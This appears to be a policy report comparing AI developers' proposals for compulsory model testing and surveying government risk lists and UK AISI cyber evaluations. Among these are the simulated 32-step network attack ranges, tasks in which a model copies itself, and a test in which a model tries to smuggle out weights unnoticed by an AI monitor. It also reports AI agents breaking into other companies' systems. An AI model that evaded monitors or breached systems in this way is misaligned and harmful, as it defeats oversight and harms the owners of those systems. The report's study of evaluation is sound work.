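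Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. One would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. Another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If a government tester then found a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed, the agency could not use the finding to block the model unless the government was serving as the official evaluator.

The plan is less strict than the aircraft inspections Amodei cited to promote it. In an accompanying essay, he pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration and argued that AI models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release, according to The Decoder. But the framework doesn't tie the outside evaluation to each launch, so an evaluator who reviews a six-monthly report may assess a model only after the public has it.

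Anthropic had its own reasons to want a restrained agency. Quartz reported that the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist, due to take effect later in 2026, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. One proposed safeguard is that no developer may suffer for reasons unrelated to its models' risks or test results. Still, a company in that position took some risk by calling for any new government power to block models.

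### OpenAI's blueprint and Amodei's evaluators

OpenAI published a rival plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the same month. In it, OpenAI asked Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release.

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded, so OpenAI was relying on publicity for the enforcement that Anthropic assigned to an agency. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted someone who noted that it was unclear what should happen if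 CAISI found a model too dangerous to deploy.

On 9 September OpenAI made a more urgent appeal. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that Congress should pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. He wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He referred readers to the June blueprint for details and didn't withdraw its rule against blocking. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the requests, but Lehane's post describes such a test as something OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model.

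Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first step was to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so they could watch how a company trains and uses its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that he started with voluntary measures because laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

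| Request | Who would test | Compulsory? | Models covered | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Independent experts, using an agency's standards | Yes | Those above a set level of capability | The agency, through licences |
| Anthropic to NTIA, June 2023 | NIST or outside researchers | Yes | Advanced models; review from 10²⁶ FLOP as a stopgap | Left open |
| Anthropic on the AI Action Plan, March 2025 | Federal agencies | Not requested | Powerful models | No new power requested |
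| Anthropic, July 2025 | The developer | Only disclosure | Those of the largest developers | The developer |
| Clark, September 2025 | CAISI | Not requested | Frontier models, American and foreign | No new power requested |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI, with periodic checks by certified private assessors | Yes, once CAISI is ready | The most capable | The developer |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The developer and an outside evaluator | Yes | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, from developers above a financial threshold | An agency or a court, depending on the option |
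| Amodei, September 2026 | Evaluators inside each company | No | Finished models and those in training | The developer |

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have asked for less, or less consistently. Microsoft's position was closest to Altman's in 2023. Nine days after his testimony, it also proposed a new agency to license highly capable models. Google preferred to leave regulation with existing sector agencies and have NIST advise them. Both companies joined the May 2026 agreements with CAISI.

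Meta has mostly defended open-weight models, which licensing would threaten more than closed ones. Meta was not part of those agreements, but it signed the White House accord on outside evaluation in September 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* does not list Microsoft among the signatories.

Elon Musk of xAI responded to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Their support committed them to little, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk's reply didn't endorse any specific policy.

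### What sincerity and self-interest predict

A developer that sincerely fears its own technology should accept tests that go against its commercial interests, and keep asking for them when its market position or the political climate changes. A self-interested developer should favour rules it already meets and resist those that would force it to change what it does.

Self-interest can also lead a company either to support strict rules or to oppose them. A company that wants to burden its rivals would support rules that it can afford to follow and they can't, while one that wants fewer restrictions on itself would oppose strict rules or ask for one mild federal law that overrides state laws. Because the two motives would lead to different positions on the same bill, evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

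Ojha observes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made these arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and still makes them now that Anthropic leads. This counts against the idea that Anthropic began to support regulation only once it had a lead to protect. But its requests did vary in strength, and they were weakest in 2025, when Washington was least receptive. Sincere lobbyists also limit their requests to what they might get, so the change is little evidence of motive.

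### Access after Bletchley

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the leading developers agreed that governments should help test their next models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not given the British institute pre-release access to their models, while Google DeepMind had given some. Anthropic, which had asked for compulsory outside tests only ten months earlier, cited practical difficulties.

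Anthropic's later conduct makes that excuse more believable. It signed an agreement with the American institute that August and now submits its systems to both institutes before release. But giving access on agreed terms is a much smaller concession than accepting a test that could stop a launch, so this is only modest evidence of sincerity.

The embedded evaluators of 2026 are a harder test because they see more. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access. UA.News reports that six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of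 model architecture, but METR may tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A company would want that whether its concern was safety or trade secrets.

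Anthropic has also chosen an evaluator with a commercial stake. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. These ties are in tension with the Advanced AI Framework, under which an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't do significant additional business with the companies they assess.

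OpenAI's version is narrower than what Altman promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Depending on the project, they can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits on its work.

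Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

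Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. His conclusion seems right so far, though the four-month pilot may grow.

In October, OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. If the employees' account is correct, this counts more heavily against OpenAI.

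### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. For the first time, American developers had to take a position on a specific law that might soon bind them.

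OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman had asked Congress for licences. It argued that such rules should come from the federal government. That did not plainly contradict Altman's request, but no federal licensing bill was close to passing. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it.

Anthropic first asked for amendments that would drop a planned state agency and limit the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

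Most large developers opposed SB 1047, even though they could easily have afforded the annual audit it required. That is considerable evidence against the theory that they mainly want barriers to entry for their rivals, and it fits the theory that they want few restrictions on themselves. Anthropic's conduct is harder to classify. In 2024 it asked California to give up much of its power to act before a disaster, and in 2026 it asked governments to take such a power. Anthropic says the models became more dangerous in between, and Mythos makes that explanation reasonable.

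### Federal law and the states

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. A developer that wants light rules would favour pre-emption whenever the federal rule is milder than the state ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have differed most over pre-emption.

In its March 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested that companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. Voluntary testing would then have helped companies avoid compulsory rules. That August, while California was considering a safety bill, SB 53, OpenAI (2025) warned Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint was more generous to the states. It would copy the main duties in their laws into federal law before overriding state laws on the same risks.

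In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were pressing for, according to the Financial Times. Under the Advanced AI Framework, Congress should override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals, and only on the same narrow subjects. Companies that complied with the federal rules could still be sued under state law. Amodei kept to this position in November 2026. He put forward principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they are meant as a minimum and that Amodei opposes broad pre-emption.

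OpenAI became more supportive of state regulation after a summer in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53, which was already in force. In September Lehane endorsed four more California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that appeal alongside the incidents involving OpenAI's own agents.

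Either could be the true cause, and the endorsements required little sacrifice because all four bills had already passed the legislature. They still had some value, since a governor can veto a bill at that stage, as Newsom did with SB 1047. OpenAI also still wanted one national system, and it accepted state laws until Congress acted.

### Testing as a barrier to competition

Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to suit the companies they regulate. He replies that Anthropic tries to spare small companies. The commentary in Lawfare cites his examples, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose some duties only on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It also notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions free them from heavier compliance burdens.

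The exemption is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that developers wanted rules to crush start-ups. A company with that aim would be unlikely to raise its proposed revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. But a rule that exempts every start-up can still favour the two or three largest companies over the next five, because fixed costs take up a larger share of revenue for a developer just above the threshold. If an outside evaluation cost $10 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.02% for one with $50 billion.

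Chinese state media made a geopolitical version of the accusation. The Global Times, as quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The rivalry is real, since Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China, but that policy has more to do with export controls than with testing.

Fortune (2026) asked an expert about OpenAI's motives after the company's August request to California. The expert thought that preventing a catastrophe might be part of OpenAI's intention, but not necessarily all of it. Such mixed motives are probably normal.

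The competition worry is stronger for Amodei's later steps than for testing. He wants the leading developers to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and he accepts that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government help. Competition law exists partly to stop market leaders from agreeing to slow down together. Such an agreement might make AI safer, but it would also shield the leading companies from competition with one another.

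### Tests that are too weak

Other critics object that developers ask for tests they can safely ignore. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the worst consequence a developer could face from a CAISI test would be embarrassing publicity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a more practical criticism, that the blueprint's main duties, including risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. The obligations build on one another, so Congress would gain little by enacting the later ones first.

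Critics make the same complaint about voluntary schemes. They told CNBC that letting AI companies write the rules is like asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks. But METR is there because Anthropic invited it, while bank inspectors work for the state and can't be sent away by the bank.

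Mowshowitz goes further and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the dangers it describes. Some readers of Amodei's essay wanted development to stop, while others thought the essay was marketing. Outlook India noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share sale.

The charges of weakness and unfair competition can both be true of the same rule. For example, a law might require expensive reports that only large companies can easily produce, but give nobody the power to stop a dangerous model.

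OpenAI's record is more consistent with wanting to avoid constraints than Anthropic's is. OpenAI asked for licences when none were close to becoming law, opposed SB 1047, a state bill with enforceable requirements, and in 2026 wanted compulsory tests that couldn't block a release. Anthropic has more often backed rules that would bind it, although it sought to weaken SB 1047 and preferred rules requiring only disclosure in 2025. Neither pattern proves a motive, because a company can sincerely believe that a particular rule is badly designed. A developer's response to a commercially damaging finding from a tester it couldn't overrule would be better evidence, but voluntary testing never puts a developer in that position.

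## The risks the tests are meant to find

Before anyone can test a model, someone has to choose which dangers to look for. "Cyberattacks" is too broad to test. A tester needs to know who might attack what, and which part of the attack the attacker can't yet do alone.

### From a risk to a threshold

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about: who would cause it, what steps they would have to complete, and where an AI model could help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* explains how its cyber team develops threat models with the National Cyber Security Centre and other partners. The team looks for scenarios that could cause significant harm, then works out which abilities a model would need in each one and how much expertise a person would need to draw those abilities out. Then it builds tests for them.

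Suppose a criminal group wants to interrupt a town's water supply and demand a ransom. Its members can break into ordinary office computers but don't know how a water plant works. The table gives invented chances of success at each step, assuming the group has completed the earlier steps.

| Step | No model | Model perfects the easier steps | Model helps with the hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the utility's office network | 50% | 100% | 50% |
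| Reach the plant's control systems | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Work out how to interrupt the supply | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Keep the operators from quickly restoring it | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| **All four steps** | **0.2%** | **2%** | **2%** |

The bottom row is the product of the four rows above it. A model that made the group certain to succeed at all three easier steps would raise its overall chance tenfold, as much as a model that only raised the hardest step from 2% to 20%. Help with any one of the easier steps could multiply the overall chance by 2.5 at most, while help with the hardest could multiply it by up to 50, so a tester with little time should start with the hardest step.

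Suppose officials will tolerate at most a 1% chance that such an attack succeeds. If the model helps only with the third step, the group reaches 1% overall when its chance of success at that step reaches 10%, so 10% is the threshold for that step. But a model that perfected the other steps would take the group past the limit without improving the third. Testers therefore have to test the whole sequence too. UK AISI planned to do this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company and industrial networks where an agent must carry out the stages of an attack in sequence.

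The threshold should depend on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service may already employ engineers who understand water plants, so a model would mainly save it time, while a novice might not get past the first step.

Testers cannot measure these chances by staging real attacks on a waterworks, so UK AISI gives models tasks of increasing difficulty, up to those that need roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert. It had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations by the time it wrote its agenda. It found that such tests often miss the full extent of a model's abilities, so specialists also probe models by hand. In practice, a threshold is usually a test result, such as completing a task that would normally take an expert. Estimating the chance of a real attack from that result takes considerable judgement and is the least certain part of the method. A careful tester would also set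 the threshold somewhat below the dangerous level, because a more capable model may arrive before the next round of tests.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, follows a similar sequence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers identify the risks, write scenarios for each, test the model, estimate the risk and judge it against criteria for what is acceptable. The developer specifies those criteria, whereas under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA sets the cyber threshold, using a classified benchmark. Outsiders can't check which attacker or bottleneck the NSA has in mind.

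### Seven lists of risks

Governments and developers have quite different lists of risks. The earliest in the table is from the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to. The EU entry is based on a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the executive order entry is based on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). "No" means only that the list does not name the risk separately.

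| List | Cyberattacks | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Biotechnology | Yes | No | Disinformation; bias, privacy and fairness as wider concerns |
| Anthropic, March 2024 | Yes | Biological | Yes, as autonomous behaviour | No | Elections, discrimination |
| UK AISI, after February 2025 | Yes | Both | Yes | No | Crime, manipulation, effects on society |
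| CAISI, June 2025 | Yes | Both | No | No | Backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes | Both, plus radiological and nuclear | Yes | No | Harmful manipulation; other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | Biological | Yes | Yes | None |

Cyberattacks are the only risk on all seven lists, but the lists serve different purposes. The Bletchley Declaration was a political statement, while developers that sign the EU code commit to assessing its four main risks every time. CAISI's remit named its three main risks only as examples.

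The division between national security and social harm was already visible at Bletchley. The governments there mentioned bias, privacy and fairness when they discussed AI in general, and cybersecurity, biotechnology and control when they turned to the most capable models. Afterwards, the British government told Parliament that attendees had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, and that they had also discussed disinformation and inequality.

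### Why the British and American lists narrowed

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the British institute in 2023 to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it took bias and freedom of speech out of the institute's remit.

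The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that the model abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the new focus matched what the public expected of such a body. Other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

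Politics probably played a part as well. That same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and the government was promoting AI as a source of economic growth. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's plans. But the change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the institute still studies manipulation, autonomous systems and AI's wider effects on society.

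The American list had narrowed before the Trump administration took office. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. National security was therefore already a large part of the old institute's testing work when Lutnick, whose own list of example risks was shorter, attacked it for censorship seven months later.

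Executive Order 14409 is narrower still because it is mainly about cyber defence. It sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Early access to a powerful hacking model lets trusted organisations find and fix their own flaws before attackers get the same model. The benefit of early access is less immediate for a model that is good at designing pathogens, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software patch. That may be why the order leaves biology out. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the testing framework weeks after rogue agents breached several companies, but the framework still tests models’ capabilities rather than their behaviour.

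### The dispute over narrowing

The usual argument for testing for only a few risks is that they are the most severe. UK AISI gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced models make worse. Anthropic chose its four 2026 risks because it considered the harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Irreversible harm is a particularly good reason to test before release, because correcting a model after complaints, as a developer might do with a biased chatbot, wouldn't contain a pathogen that had already been released.

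Critics reply that bias is already hurting people. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation for data and AI, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that bias had been removed from the AI Security Institute's remit. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. A list that ranks risks by worst possible outcome will leave out harms like these, even if they affect many people and are far more certain.

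UK AISI also considers whether a government-backed research body is best placed to supply the solutions to a risk. This is much easier to argue for weapons than for discrimination in hiring, which regulators and universities can study without secret information. CAISI also has too little money to test for everything. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press.

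Another argument is that some risks are easier to measure than others. An attack on a test computer either works or fails, but people disagree about what counts as fair. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group and 25 in the second are qualified. If it selects every qualified applicant and nobody else, it treats equally qualified people alike, yet it picks twice as many from the first group. Whether that is discrimination depends on the tester's standard of fairness.

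This argument doesn't explain the lists very well, though. A tester can detect some bias simply by submitting the same application under different names and comparing the results. But the EU and UK AISI both kept manipulation on their lists, and it is hard to measure. In 2024 Anthropic called autonomous behaviour inherently hard to measure and still wanted tests for it.

A better reason for caution is that officials who test models for bias may end up judging which opinions a model should express. Kyle mentioned bias and freedom of speech together, and Lutnick's complaint about censorship suggests a similar worry. But the American government has still asked for some judgements of this kind. The Commerce Department told CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, and testers can hardly do that without judging what the models write.

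Kyle's letter only partly explains who will test for bias instead. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and his department's efforts to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Both may be useful, but he did not describe either as a team that examines frontier models before release. A regulator may find the bias later, after a company has built the model into a product and people have used it. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact was more broadly concerned that decisions about training data would pass to the largest internet platforms.

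Some subjects have lost more coverage than others. British testers still cover some harm to consumers, because the criminal misuse team deals with fraud. Governments mentioned privacy at Bletchley, but it is not named on any of the later lists.

The EU has taken a middle course. Early drafts of its code included violations of fundamental rights among the named risks, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The final version names four risks, but developers are still expected to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The rules can therefore still cover bias, although the developer decides whether the risk is serious enough to test. The arguments for narrowing the tests are good reasons to keep weapons specialists working on weapons, but weaker reasons to have no public tester of bias.

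### Loss of control

Loss of control is hard to fit into a threat model because it doesn't require a human attacker. The harm would come from a model that acts against its operators' wishes and that they can't readily stop. UK AISI borrows methods from nuclear and aviation safety, such as fault trees, which trace a possible failure back to its causes. It then divides a dangerous ability into smaller ones and tests each. For example, it uses 50 tasks to test whether a model can copy itself across the internet. In another evaluation, a model doing a legitimate job also tries to smuggle out a model's weights without a second AI model noticing.

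Such tests show whether a model could escape control, but testers need behaviour tests to find out whether it would try. They also need to agree on what counts as loss of control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition. The International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain it, while the EU code doesn't require it to be irreversible. The definition in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, would cover a chatbot that ignores a request to keep its answers short.

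Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Testers can look for deviations in a safe environment, but nobody can stage the strict case, so its threshold has to rest on warning signs. Stix and colleagues would also examine where people use a model, what tools it has and what it may do with them, because they consider these easier to control today than the model's own tendencies.

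These difficulties probably help explain why CAISI's 2025 remit, which focused on demonstrable risks, left out loss of control. Britain took the opposite view. In his letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves, and argued that the government could not ignore that danger merely because its extent was unknown. American policy has since moved closer to this position. In October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance on agents that take significant actions without being instructed to, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

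### Automated AI research

Of the seven lists, only Anthropic's 2026 list names automated research separately. Unlike a cyberattack, automated research has no victim, and developers want it. It is also hard for a government to test from outside, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. Other list-makers may have regarded it as a possible cause of the harms they already named.

The case for listing automated research separately is that it affects every other threshold. Suppose a tester sets a threshold low enough to give six months' warning at the current rate of progress. If automated research doubles that rate, the warning shrinks to three months, and tests on the old schedule may come too late.

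## Automated tests of what models can do

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered cybersecurity, biology and software development. The results are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since. No model could complete any of UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

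These tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. UK AISI grades their difficulty by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge up to ten or more years in the field.

The scores are less precise than they look. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports later expert-level results of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error. The two published scores for Mythos Preview, 73% and 68.6%, differ by more than the 2.8 points between the two models.

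Capture-the-flag challenges also test one skill at a time. A model that can crack a password file may still be unable to decide which machine to attack next. The institute began to build its own simulated networks partly because the challenges lacked this complexity, were unrealistic and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

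One of these networks, or cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections). The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range. To reach the database, a model has to survey the network, exploit weak software, steal login credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software (work out how it functions without its source code). The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

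The model works as an agent in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. That is far more than a model can take in at once, so the software around it periodically condenses the record of what the model has done.

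Long sequences are hard because a small chance of failure at each step compounds. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of the 32 steps and couldn't retry any of them, it would finish only about 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish about 52% of the time. A model in the range can retry, so its real odds are different, but the example shows how a modest gain in reliability can produce a large jump in completed attacks.

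In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

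UK AISI then received a newer version of the same model. In May it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The range is easier to attack than many real targets because nobody defends it and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off a security alert. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems after someone had given it access to the network.

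### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded 6 times, is twice as good as the older one, which succeeded 3 times. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. A model with a true rate below that range would succeed three or more times in ten less than 2.5% of the time, and a model with a rate above it would succeed three or fewer times less than 2.5% of the time.

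| Model on The Last Ones | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The attempts on The Last Ones therefore don't establish that the newer version is better, though it may well be, and its success on Cooling Tower suggests that it is. The identical scores of GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview also don't show that those two models are equally capable.

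Even the difference between zero and three successes in ten attempts is uncertain, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten about 6% of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative here because it gives partial credit.

If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so 40 runs at that price would cost about $3,400. A government can easily afford that, but the time available before a launch may be a tighter limit. UK AISI has since released optstop, a free tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

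More attempts on the same range would still test a model against only one network. The model might do much better or worse on a network with different software and different set-up mistakes.

For some purposes, though, three successes are enough, because they show that the model can complete the whole attack, and an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. At a success rate of 7%, ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. On a defended network, the attempts would not be independent, because an early failure might alert the security team.

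### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

UK AISI tracks cyber ability with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. For example, the institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

To produce such an estimate, the institute first assigns a human completion time to each of its narrow tasks, which are self-contained and test particular skills. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to estimate the model's horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Finally, it fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date and uses the curve to calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

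In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about two hours in two years if it doubled every eight months, and to about nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months.

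The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was removed from the data. METR's data on software tasks, a broader but related set, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. The rapid trend is therefore unlikely to depend on one unusual model or on UK AISI's choice of tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the models solved nearly everything in the test, so it couldn't show where their reliability falls off. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too when testers removed the token limit.

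The token limit probably also makes progress look slower than it is. UK AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on The Last Ones, so that scores would be comparable over time. But recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the limit lowers recent models' scores the most. Without the limit, success rates were so high that the institute couldn't calculate horizons.

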